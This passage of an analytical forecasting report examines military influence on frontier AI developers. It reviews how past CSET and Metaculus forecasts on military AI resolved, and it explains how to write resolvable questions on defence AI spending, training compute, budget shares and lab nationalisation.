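Classified work causes the opposite error, because it can matter greatly without leaving a public trace. Suppose a secret military project to train a frontier model would have a 20% chance of becoming visible within a year. A year without visible signs has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and should lower a forecast of 10% only to about 8%. Secrecy is less of a problem for very large projects. A computing cluster big enough to rival those of the leading developers needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders would probably notice it,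 even if they couldn't tell what it was for.

### Dividing by the size of the industry

Almost every number connected with AI is rising, so most military numbers would rise even if the military's influence stayed the same. If a military measure grows by a fraction m and the comparable industry measure by a fraction i, its growth relative to the industry is

(1 + m)/(1 + i) − 1.

Absolute and relative measures of public computing power can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public-sector AI clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, public computing power grew 34-fold in six years but fell by 91% relative to private computing power. A forecaster who looked only at the 34-fold growth would conclude that governments were becoming much more important in AI. "Public"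 here includes universities and civilian agencies, so the military trend could be different.

Contracts should also be compared with the developer's revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A $100 million military contract would have been more than twice the 2023 revenue, but about 0.3% of the revenue from those nine months of 2026.

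For lobbying, the result depends on the denominator. Defense Daily, reporting on an OpenSecrets study, said that lobbying by AI-focused defence start-ups grew by more than 60% in a year. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose by 61% in the year to the third quarter, so the start-ups' lobbying hardly grew relative to that of those three companies.

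The result is different when the defence firms are compared with the wider industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbying firms' income from AI work was 38% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted nearly 170% more AI lobbyists over three years, or about 39% a year. By either measure, the defence firms' lobbying rose roughly 15% relative to the industry's. The periods don't match exactly, but the broader comparison is better because OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had unusual reasons to lobby, including the prospect of new regulation. A relative increase of 15% in a total of about $10 million is still a very small signal.

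Some indicators still rise after dividing by industry size. By Dawson and colleagues' count, federal AI obligations grew almost elevenfold in two years, from $675 million to $7.2 billion. Even if the four large technology companies' capital spending had grown by 77% in both years, it would only have about tripled. Federal buying therefore grew faster than private investment. The reasons to discount that growth are relabelling and the identity of the vendors.

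### Where public evidence runs out

Acceleration has the weakest public indicators. Revenue and computing shares measure what the military contributes, but not how much sooner a capability arrives. The rivalry route is even harder to measure, because its main effect could be that nobody proposes a slowdown. If developers expect the White House to refuse a pause, they may never ask for one, so there would be no refusals to count.

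Changes in research priorities are nearly as hard to see. A company that drops a safety project to free staff for defence work has no reason to announce it, and outsiders would rarely know the project existed.

There is less public evidence about China on all three claims. Military procurement notices show some of what the Chinese armed forces buy, but not whether the armed forces influence what a leading laboratory trains. Sabotage may leave no public evidence in any country, since the attacker will want to stay hidden and the victim may mistake the damage for an accident.

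State control leaves the clearest public evidence, at least in the United States, but even a court case might not show whether a takeover had a military motive.

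## How earlier forecasts about military AI turned out

The best-documented forecasts about military AI date from 2020 to 2022, so some can now be compared with what happened. Many others can't be checked, either because they have no outcome yet or because the forecasting platform lost its data. Where outcomes exist, forecasters often expected recent trends to last longer than they did. In the largest study, the experts who were worse at forecasting some of the details seem to have been right about the main question. Forecasters' accuracy on measurable details can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the larger question.

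### How the CSET study worked

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran that study in 2021. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes how CSET approached the question of what would happen to the relationship between the DoD and Silicon Valley over the next five years. The question was too broad to forecast directly. "Silicon Valley" meant American technology companies that don't depend on DoD contracts, wherever they are based.

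CSET surveyed 17 people from the DoD, industry and universities, including employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used interviews to choose two outcome measures: contracts between the DoD and industry, and the DoD's access to people trained in technology. It also chose six factors that might affect their relationship: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technology, the strength of the US technology sector, political polarisation, distrust of the military and government, and employee protests. Factors such as distrust can't be forecast directly, so CSET picked 19 metrics to represent the factors and outcomes.

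Ten of the 17 experts expected the relationship between the DoD and Silicon Valley to improve, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. CSET called it a forecast disagreement when people expect different events, and a factor disagreement when they expect the same events to have different effects. For example, 14 of the experts thought Chinese aggression would bring the DoD and Silicon Valley closer. A good forecast of China's behaviour could settle the argument if the experts differed only over how aggressive China would be, but not if they differed over how companies would react.

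The experts mostly agreed about what would affect the relationship. The main exception was the strength of the US technology sector. Four of the ten optimists thought a stronger sector would improve the relationship, and none of the other seven did (p = 0.07, so this could be chance). The optimists and the rest also gave significantly different forecasts for three metrics: large technology companies' revenue, the value of their DoD contracts, and public confidence in the military. Testing 19 metrics at the 5% level would produce about one such difference by chance.

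CSET then put the metrics on Foretell, its public forecasting platform, to see which side a crowd would support. By November 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts. The crowd had an advantage because it could update its forecasts as new data arrived, while the experts answered only once. For most metrics, the experts chose one of five bands around the historical trend, so their average forecasts look more precise than they are.

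### The forecasts and the outcomes

| Metric | Experts | Crowd | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five technology companies' DoD contracts, year to mid-2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion | None available |
| Defense Innovation Unit transitions, 2023 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 10 |
| Employee protest within a year | 46% | 25% | None available |
| Share of top US AI papers with DoD funding, 2023 | 3.5% | 5.6% | None for 2023 (4.4% in 2021) |
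| Five technology companies' revenue, year to mid-2024 | $2.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | About $1.7 trillion |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 29% | 31% | About 38% |

The five companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft. The revenue outcome is the sum of their published quarterly results, and the confidence outcome comes from Gallup's 2024 survey.

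**Transitions.** The Defense Innovation Unit helps the armed forces buy commercial technology. A "transition" is a successful prototype that the military goes on to buy in quantity. Defense News (2024) reported 10 transitions in fiscal 2023, down from 17 the year before, so the experts' forecast was 48% too high and the crowd's 96% too high. By the time the question closed in April 2022, the crowd had lowered its forecast to 17.7, with an 80% range of 9.9 to 27.3 that only just included the outcome. These later figures come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Defense Innovation Unit transitions change* (2021), an archived page from the platform that succeeded Foretell.

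The experts' forecast almost exactly matched the historical trend, so extrapolating that trend would have worked about as well. Assuming no change from the 11 transitions of 2020 would have been even more accurate for 2023 but six too low for 2022, because the number varies a lot from year to year.

It is also a poor measure of military influence. One project counted in 2023 led to a contract worth up to $350 million, the largest to come out of the unit by then. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the unit couldn't judge its own progress well, partly because it had set no measurable near-term goals.

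**Contracts.** The five companies had $878 million of DoD contracts in the year to March 2021, so both groups expected strong growth. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021) has no outcome because the platform voided the question after losing access to its data supplier, Bloomberg Government.

Much depends on the definition, as a substitute figure shows. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet won about $28 billion of military and intelligence contracts between 2018 and 2022. That averages $5.6 billion a year for only three of the five companies, and the Watson Institute, which published the research, thinks the true figure is probably much higher. But the estimate can't show which forecast was closer, because it includes intelligence agencies and may count the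 contracts' maximum values instead of the money actually committed.

One question was whether employees of one of the five companies would organise a protest against its work with the DoD. In November 2021, Google was trying to win a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract, which could have triggered a protest (Carpenter, 2021). Thousands of employees had successfully opposed a similar bid in 2018. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* (2022) shows only that the platform suspended a version of the question.

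If there was a protest, the experts' average forecast has a Brier score of 0.29 and the crowd's has 0.56. If there wasn't, the scores are 0.21 and 0.06.

Experts disagreed widely around the average. Page and Aiken (2021), in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, reported that individual experts' answers ranged from 8% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With a spread that wide, individual experts score on average about 0.09 worse than the average forecast, whatever the outcome. Combining forecasts therefore helps even when they all come from experts.

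The experts expected the DoD's share of funding for leading AI papers to keep falling, while the crowd expected it to level off. The platform never resolved the question for 2023. For 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021) gives 4.4%, below the crowd's final forecast of 5.3%, which slightly favours the experts. However, some of the apparent fall may come from the method, because the Initiative counted citations for the 2021 papers only up to the end of that year, while older papers had more time to collect them.

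### Experts against the crowd

The experts came closer on transitions, and the crowd came closer on revenue and confidence in the military. Two yes-or-no questions from the same study have fairly clear answers. The experts gave a 16% chance that China would seize a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months, and the crowd gave 8%. China did not seize one, so the crowd scored better (0.006 against 0.026). The experts gave a 10% chance that the United States would acknowledge within a year that an autonomous drone had selected and attacked a person, and the crowd gave 17%. The United States made no such acknowledgement, so the experts scored better (0.010 against 0.029).

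The crowd thus won three comparisons and the experts two, which is far too few to say that either is generally better. The size of their shared errors is more informative. On revenue, the crowd was closer than the experts but still about 35% too high. The forecasts came soon after the pandemic had caused a surge in online business. Both groups seem to have assumed that growth would stay unusually fast, and averaging more forecasts doesn't remove an error that nearly all forecasters make.

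### Right about the question, wrong about the details

On all three metrics where the experts disagreed, the crowd sided with those who expected no improvement in the relationship. The outcomes for revenue and public confidence were also closer to those experts' forecasts. A policymaker who used the crowd to settle the disagreement, as CSET proposed, would have become more pessimistic about the relationship.

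Yet the relationship seems to have improved by CSET's definition, which was a greater flow of information, technology and talent between the two sides. When the five years ended in August 2026, several frontier developers had DoD contracts and GenAI.mil was in wide use. Anthropic was the obvious exception. The ten optimists were probably right about the main question, even though they were further off on at least two of the three metrics.

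One explanation is that those metrics had little to do with the relationship. Most of the experts thought growing distrust of the military would harm the relationship. Distrust grew by more than either group predicted, and the companies signed contracts anyway. Chinese military pressure may have cancelled out the effect, but a simpler explanation is that AI became much more useful. None of the six factors directly covered how much soldiers and office staff would want the companies' products.

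The nearest factor was the strength of the technology sector, the only one whose effect the experts couldn't agree on. They disagreed about causes, so no crowd forecast of revenue or investment could have settled the question.

Another problem was that CSET's contract metric covered only the five largest technology companies. It would have missed the DoD's later agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, even though CSET had spoken to employees of the first two. Grouping the five together also hid differences between them. Tech Inquiry, a research group, argued that technology companies varied in their attitudes to military contracts and that there was no general divide between Silicon Valley and Washington. In its analysis, Facebook and Apple mostly stayed out of major military work, while most other well-known companies took part.

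The protest metric could have misled even a forecaster who predicted the protests correctly, because Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Employees protested again in 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a call for limits on military AI, but both companies signed contracts for classified work. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' influence.

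### The "biggest miss"

In August 2020, Foretell asked how much the DoD would spend on AI research contracts in the second half of the year. The crowd's mean forecast was $441 million. When Foretell opened a follow-up question the next January, it gave the outcome as $302.8 million and called this the crowd's biggest miss to date.

The miss appears to have been a data error. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) records that the question resolved in April 2021 in the $400 million to $500 million band, which the crowd had considered most likely, with a probability of 35%.

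The probable cause is late reporting, though this is an inference because there is no known official explanation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021), a later version of the follow-up question, states that contracts can take up to 90 days to appear in the federal procurement database, and it no longer mentions a big miss. Many contracts from autumn 2020 would still have been missing in January 2021, but most should have appeared by late April.

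With the correction, the crowd's forecast beats an uninformed guess. Under Brier's original formula, where lower scores are better, giving each of the five possible answers 20% would have scored 0.80. The crowd's forecast scores 0.85 with the January figure, which is worse, and 0.59 with the April result, which is clearly better.

Observers could easily have blamed the miss on forecasters confusing headlines about contracts with actual spending, an error that probably never happened. In 2020, for example, Inside Defense reported that the DoD's AI centre had awarded Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $800 million over five years. Anyone who accepted this explanation in January would have lowered their next forecast to correct for the supposed error.

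Another forecast had a larger relative error. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021) reports that the crowd expected $94.6 million in grants for the third quarter of 2020, while the outcome was $41.3 million. Incomplete data could explain some of that gap too, but no corrected figure is known.

### Three worlds for 2025

CSET had also tried to forecast the wider setting. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described three scenarios based on US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry:

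- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions are high and the economy is weak. Private money for speculative AI projects dries up and defence funding grows.
- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall, the AI industry booms and companies hire remote staff around the world.
- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions are high and the AI industry booms. Technology companies increasingly resist security restrictions.

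Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, used forecasts from Foretell's crowd to compare possible future worlds. For each metric, they divided the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection of the historical trend by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the "trend departure" was 142/156, or about 0.9. Results like this pointed to the two high-tension worlds and slightly favored the one in which the AI industry booms.

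That world was the closest to what happened. In the spring of 2025, the United States and China imposed tariffs of more than 100% on each other, then agreed to a truce. Capital spending by the four large technology companies reached about $410 billion that year.

The scenario's details fit less well. Aiken and Page expected a boom in health screening, driverless cars and robotics after the pandemic, but the boom that followed was driven by chatbots and other general models. They also expected more conflict between the defence and technology sectors. But in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and four frontier developers accepted DoD contracts. ExecutiveGov's *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* describes a department reaching out to commercial firms. The serious conflict came a year later, when the DoD and Anthropic disagreed over how the department could use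 a model. The scenario had imagined disputes over hiring and trade.

Some forecasts of specific metrics were wrong even though the broader scenario they pointed to was right. The crowd expected US-China trade to fall to $491 billion in 2020 and be $505 billion in 2021. Census Bureau data later showed nearly $560 billion and more than $650 billion for those years. Trade recovered while political relations stayed bad, so trade was a weak measure of tension.

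The largest trend departure was 5.2, for remote software jobs. It counted in favour of "Virtually Integrated", probably the least accurate of the three worlds. Page and colleagues didn't combine the predictors into an overall score for each world, partly because doing so would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. A temporary effect of the pandemic would have dominated a simple average.

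A random choice among the three worlds would have had a one-in-three chance of being right, so the success is only modest evidence that the method works.

### Forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports the median answers below from professional forecasters from Metaculus. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published it in September 2022.

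| Question | Median forecast |
| --- | --- |
| US uses a neural network in nuclear command and control by 2028, and this is public by 2038 | 20% |
| China does the same | 15% |
| US fields weapons on an uncrewed naval vessel | September 2025 |
| China does the same | May 2026 |
| China's share of high-impact AI papers in 2027 | 30% (about 24% in 2021) |
| Chinese military action in contested territory, with at least five deaths, before 2028 | 27% |
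| US-China air or naval incident with military casualties, before 2028 | 19% |
| China abandons its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, by 2028 | 5% |
| Chinese nuclear test by 2028 | 8% |

There are no known official resolutions, and most of the questions stay open until at least January 2028. The two median dates for armed naval vessels have passed, but that alone doesn't make the forecasts wrong, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date. For the United States, the forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date after October 2027.

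In the first two rows, the published figure is lower for China than for the United States, even though the forecasters thought China was more likely to put a neural network into its nuclear systems. This is because the figures also depend on whether the public would find out. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of doing it and a 35% chance that the public would find out, which multiply to 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 11%. The American question could therefore resolve "no" in 2038 even if the United States had done it.

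Wehsener and colleagues published these forecasts two months before the release of ChatGPT. The questions concern specialised tasks such as planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals. They exclude AI used in wargames, although Chinese researchers have since used a general model for something similar. Even a perfect score would therefore reveal little about military influence on frontier developers.

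### How far to trust a trend

The trend-based forecasts of transitions and revenue were between 35% and 96% too high, but military AI contracting grew much more than expected, so it would be wrong to lower every such forecast. Fortune (2024) found that most AI contract awards by the DoD and the Department of Homeland Security over the previous two years were worth $1 million to $10 million. Within a year, the DoD had signed four frontier developers to contracts with far higher ceilings, and by 2026 federal AI obligations had grown many times over.

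A forecast of a military AI quantity two or three years ahead should therefore cover at least the range from half to twice the trend value. For spending, the upper end should be higher still, because a single new product can create demand that doesn't show up in past contracts.

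## Writing questions that can be resolved

Most published questions about military AI would be hard to resolve as written, usually because an ordinary word such as "spend", "research" or "nationalise" turns out to have several meanings when someone has to decide the answer. The question writer can fix most of these problems in advance, but the revised question is usually longer and narrower.

### The 2023 list

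In December 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *AI safety forecasting questions*, the list that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Its questions are in 13 groups, on subjects from the speed of AI progress to public opinion. One group is about militarisation. Another, about who will be at the forefront of AI research, also includes questions about governments and armed forces.

Three stars mark the most important questions and one star the least important. Many three-star questions also have labels that suggest what to do with them:

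- **FT:** put it in a forecasting tournament.
- **UF:** it looks like a forecasting question but may be impossible, or too much work, to resolve.
- **FE:** make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities.
- **RP:** start a longer research project.
- **DG:** gather data.

Only four of the 24 questions in the militarisation group have three stars. Three of those four have the UF label, and they are about whether a company, the US government or the Chinese government would effectively become a world government within 30 years if it developed transformative AI first and kept control of it. The only FT question in the group is whether any nation will build autonomous, AI-operated battle drones or robots by 2025, 2030 or 2050. Even this question needs more work, because the list doesn't define "autonomous", and a drone that can steer itself to a target after losing its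 radio link might already qualify.

The two-star questions are closer to the subject of this forecast. They include the growth of military AI spending in several countries and the AI share of military budgets. These questions have no labels, so anyone who uses them has to work out how to resolve them.

### Fifty billion dollars

One two-star question in the forefront group is when a nation's military will first spend the equivalent of $50 billion on AI research, "adjusted for inflation after 2023". The $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a good test of this wording. Breaking Defense describes all of it as research and development money.

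To convert the threshold, multiply $50 billion by the rise in consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put its price index at 333.020 in April 2026, the month of the request. Two years earlier the index was 313.548 after rising 3.4% in a year, which implies about 303.2 for April 2023. The threshold is then 50 × 333.0/303.2, or $54.9 billion, and the request falls just short. Other months give other answers:

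| Starting month | Price month | Threshold | Is $54.6 billion enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | January 2026 | $54.4 billion | Yes |
| April 2023 | April 2026 | $54.9 billion | No |
| January 2024 | April 2026 | $54.0 billion | Yes |
| January 2024 | October 2026 | $54.7 billion | No |

All four rows are reasonable readings of "adjusted for inflation after 2023". The simplest fix is to write a dollar figure for each year into the question. A threshold that starts at $55 billion for fiscal 2027 and rises 2.5% a year would be $57.8 billion for fiscal 2029, regardless of actual inflation.

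The next choice is the stage of spending, which could be the request, the appropriation by Congress, the obligation or the outlay (the actual payment). If the question counts appropriations, the answer so far is clearly "no", because the committees' bills offered DAWG only a few billion dollars. If it counts outlays, the answer would probably be "no" even if Congress granted the full request, because the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the $53.6 billion for drones a "multi-year investment". For example, if the department paid out 20% in the first year, 50% in the second and 30% in the third (hypothetical shares), the highest annual outlay would be about $27 billion.

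Outlays are closest to the ordinary meaning of "spend", but final figures come out late. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, a table in a 2026 publication, has actual figures for fiscal 2024 but only preliminary ones for 2025. With the same delay, a question about actual research funding in fiscal 2028 would stay open until 2030. Appropriations are a better basis for most questions because the laws are public and have exact dates.

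"Research" is harder to define. The US budget has separate research and procurement accounts, but their names don't reliably show what the money buys. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources, told reporters that the Pentagon can buy items with research money, though typically not a large lot of one thing. Another official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers procurement, operations, training and sustainment. The request's research accounts also include $16.3 billion to strengthen industrial suppliers, with priority for makers of missile and rocket-motor parts. A question that defined research by account name would count all of DAWG's money, most of which a definition based on purpose would exclude.

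The definition of AI makes the largest difference. The table applies four definitions to the same fiscal 2027 request.

| What counts as AI research | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Everything for autonomy and AI, including DAWG's ordinary budget | $103.5 billion |
| DAWG alone | $54.6 billion |
| AI infrastructure, AI projects, and software that lets drones work together | $53.4 billion |
| The same without infrastructure | $7.4 billion |

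The largest figure is 14 times the smallest. Only the first definition clearly passes $54.9 billion, and about half of that total is for drones and defences against them. The smallest figure still includes $2.4 billion for secret projects that outsiders can't check.

In questions about other countries' spending, "the equivalent of" a dollar amount is ambiguous because it depends on the exchange rate used. If China's armed forces spent 250 billion yuan on AI research, that would be about $36 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, but $63 billion at 4 yuan to the dollar, a rate that might better reflect lower Chinese prices.

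A workable version compares the money Congress provides under budget lines chosen in advance with a fixed dollar figure. The research lines are easy to find because the DoD publishes a list of its research programmes with each budget, as in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). However, this version no longer covers every nation, and it measures support for military AI in general instead of research in the usual sense.

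### Compute that nobody discloses

Another two-star question is whether the military will be the part of the US government that first produces an AI trained with at least 1/20th of the compute of the largest training run at the time.

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, and a military project would have even more reason to keep quiet. Suppose outsiders estimate the largest run at 10^27 operations and a government run at 6 × 10^25, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The best guess is that the government run used 6% as much compute as the largest run, just above the 5% threshold. But the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7% to 54%, so no one could resolve the question from these estimates.

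The question also has no deadline, and it has no answer if the government never trains such a model. "Produces" is unclear because the government might order a contractor to train the model.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations removes the need to know the largest run. It also matches the Californian law's definition of a frontier model. Hardware can then serve as a proxy. The compute available for a training run is

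C = N × F × u × T,

where N is the number of chips, F is each chip's speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and T is the time in seconds. With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, at 40% of full speed for 90 days, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips.

The DoD's planned "AI Arsenal" would replace scattered clusters with government-owned infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop, so a cluster of that size could appear in procurement records. But a large cluster would show only that the DoD could train such a model. The DoD might instead use the chips to run models that companies had already trained. The hardware proxy therefore works best as a separate question or as evidence for a panel.

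It also helps to split the original question in two. The first is whether any part of the US government will direct such a run by a given date. The second is whether the military will direct it, and this question is void if no such run takes place.

### The AI share of a military budget

The list also includes the percentage of the US, Chinese and median EU military budgets that will go to AI and autonomous weapons in 2027, 2037 and 2047. A percentage requires definitions of both this spending and the total military budget, while a dollar figure requires only the first. However, a percentage looks easier to compare across countries.

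The DoD requested $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027. Of that, $343.7 billion is for research and $413.1 billion is for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) covers both drones and the technology to stop them, a category that is broader than DAWG but leaves out most AI computing. MeriTalk reports that the comparable category in the Senate committee's bill is only $6.2 billion.

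| Money counted | Budget it is divided by | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAWG request, $54.6 billion | Research request | 15.9% |
| All autonomy and AI requests, $103.5 billion | Whole request | 7.1% |
| Drones and counter-drone technology, $75 billion | Whole request | 5.2% |
| Drones and counter-drone technology, $6.2 billion | Senate committee's bill, $1,073 billion | 0.6% |

A forecaster who correctly predicted what Congress would do could still be off by a factor of ten or more if the person resolving the question had a different row in mind.

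For the United States, a question about AI's share of the defence budget should name the budget lines to count and the law that sets the total. Even then, the share could rise because the total fell, so a dollar threshold is usually better. China is harder because it publishes a single defence total with no figure for AI. Sempere's list has a similar problem with a question about the Chinese government's spending on training AI models, and leaves the figure to a panel, noting that China "will probably not tell you directly". A panel's estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, so the answer to whether the Chinese share is above 5% would depend mostly on the panel's guess.

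### What counts as nationalisation

The list has separate questions on whether the US, China or an EU government will nationalise an AI lab, but it doesn't define nationalisation. The word covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a government can buy shares in a lab or take control of it without doing both.

In June 2026, politicians in Washington were discussing public ownership stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) described a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to collect shares through a tax, and quoted Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warning that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier labs. The DoD has also requested $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in AI hardware, among other things. The fund could make the military a shareholder in an AI company without giving it any say over what the company trains.

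Some existing questions cover part of this. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires the government to assume "ownership or control" of a major laboratory "such as OpenAI, DeepMind, or similar entities", but doesn't define control. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes a relationship that merely resembles the one between the government and military contractors. That exclusion is useful because it prevents disputes over whether each large defence contract counts as nationalization.

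A better test is whether the government either holds more than half of the votes in a developer or, as in the AIR-10 workshop's test, both decides when training starts and stops and receives the finished model. Neither a 10% stake without votes nor an order to serve the military before other customers would qualify.

The author also has to say which companies count. Sempere's list defines a "leading lab" as one that, in the last two years, has carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest at the time. That would include companies with 1% of the leader's compute, and applying it would again depend on undisclosed compute figures. Naming the companies is simpler, although a list made in 2026 might miss an important developer in 2030. To reduce that risk, the author can let a panel add one or two companies each year, before forecasting on that year begins.

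### Public sources, councils and proxies

A public source is the best choice when the answer already appears in an official document, as with an appropriation or a majority shareholding. It costs little, and anyone can check the result. But its definitions may change, or it may disappear, as when the successor to the forecasting platform Foretell lost access to its contract data. Every question should name a second source, and the organisers should save a copy of the first reading.

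A resolution council suits questions where the facts are public but someone has to interpret them, such as whether a particular order gives the government control of a company. If five members each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for three members. The gain is smaller if they all read the same misleading news report. Adding members does little to help with questions about classified programmes, because the council has no access to secret information.

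The direct cost is modest. Paying five people $1,000 a day to each spend two days a year on ten questions would cost $40,000 over four years. Keeping the same people willing to serve may be harder. Forecasters may also start predicting the members' opinions instead of events, but publishing a few decisions on invented cases before forecasting opens would reduce this.

A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for something unobservable, as chip purchases can for secret training. Proxies are easy to measure, but they can stop tracking the real subject, as some of the CSET study's metrics probably did. A proxy is most useful when the question's author writes down why it should track the claim and what would make it stop doing so.

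Errors in resolution matter most for rare events. If an event has a 2% chance and the resolver gets the answer wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the chance of a "yes" is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%.

Most "yes" answers would then be mistakes. Questions about takeovers should therefore require strong evidence, such as a signed order or a company filing, even if that means missing a few real cases.

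### Secrets, new names and announcements

Nobody can resolve a question about a secret programme until the programme becomes public. The question writer can instead ask whether the programme will be publicly known by a certain date. As with the questions about AI in nuclear command, forecasters should then estimate separately whether the programme exists and whether the public would find out about it by then.

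Another way to handle secrecy is to ask about media reports. One question on Sempere's list is whether reputable media will report that the US or Chinese government or military has secretly launched a project to build AI as capable as a human. This question can be resolved, but a single false report could resolve it as "yes". Requiring reports from two outlets with independent sources would reduce that risk.

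Errors caused by new names are easier to prevent. The Pentagon dissolved its Replicator drone programme in late 2025 and absorbed it into DAWG, according to Defense One (2026). Some publications spell out DAWG as "Defense Autonomous Working Group". Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced, may soon take over some of DAWG's work. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the command has a target activation date of 1 October 2027 and would have its own powers over buying autonomous systems. A question about DAWG's budget in fiscal 2029 could therefore resolve at zero even if spending on drones rose.

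Reorganisations can also make a budget appear to grow. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of unmanned systems, so part of DAWG's 24,000% increase may be money that other offices would otherwise have requested. A good question covers "DAWG and any body that takes over most of its work" and compares totals for the same functions in both years.

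A question about an announcement should specify what has to follow it. Sempere lists a question on whether a government will "openly announce" a project to build human-level AI, and notes that the phrase needs a definition. In October, a careless resolver could have answered "yes" on the day President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which has no laboratory. The question should require a signed law, a contract or committed money to resolve "yes".

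### Questions that almost always resolve "no"

Many important events are unlikely in any four-year period, and forecasters learn little about their own skill from questions about them. If the true chance is 2%, a forecast of 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196 and a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.0260. The chance that ten independent questions all resolve "no" is 82% if each event has a 2% chance and 35% if each has a 10% chance, so ten "no" answers favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 2.3.

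These questions cover most of what matters about state control, so it is better to keep them and pair each with a question about a milder event that could happen sooner. For example, a question about a takeover can be paired with one about a compulsory order. Using several thresholds for the same quantity serves the same purpose. If Congress provides $12 billion, a question with only a $55 billion threshold resolves "no", but adding a $10 billion threshold would show that something changed.

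### Questions already on forecasting platforms

Most existing questions are about state control. They include Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), the two Manifold questions above, and a market that Octagon AI quotes. One exception is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024), which is about companies rather than states. The table gives the latest dated forecast known for each question, along with related Manifold questions.

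| Question | Platform | Forecast | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government takes control of a US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | 20% (82 forecasters) | 18 November 2025 |
| US government owns or controls a major laboratory before 2029 | Manifold | 23% | September 2025 |
| US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2030 | Market quoted by Octagon AI | 40% | June 2026 |
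| Top US laboratory nationalised by 2030 | Manifold | 42% | January 2025 |
| OpenAI nationalised, or subject to the Defense Production Act, by mid-2030 | Manifold | 32% | January 2025 |
| US or UK nationalises a frontier laboratory by 2035 | Manifold | 44% | January 2025 |
| An AI company is a military power five years after AGI | Metaculus | 6% (59 forecasters) | 9 November 2025 |

These forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. If the 20% before 2029 and the 40% before 2030 were both right about the same event, a takeover that hadn't happened by the start of 2029 would have a 25% chance of happening that year, compared with only about 7% a year until then. The difference probably comes from different dates, wording and participants. Manifold's figures from January 2025 are also odd, because adding five years and a second country raised the forecast by only two percentage points.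 All but one of the forecasts predate the events of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the current odds.

### Ten questions for 2027–2030

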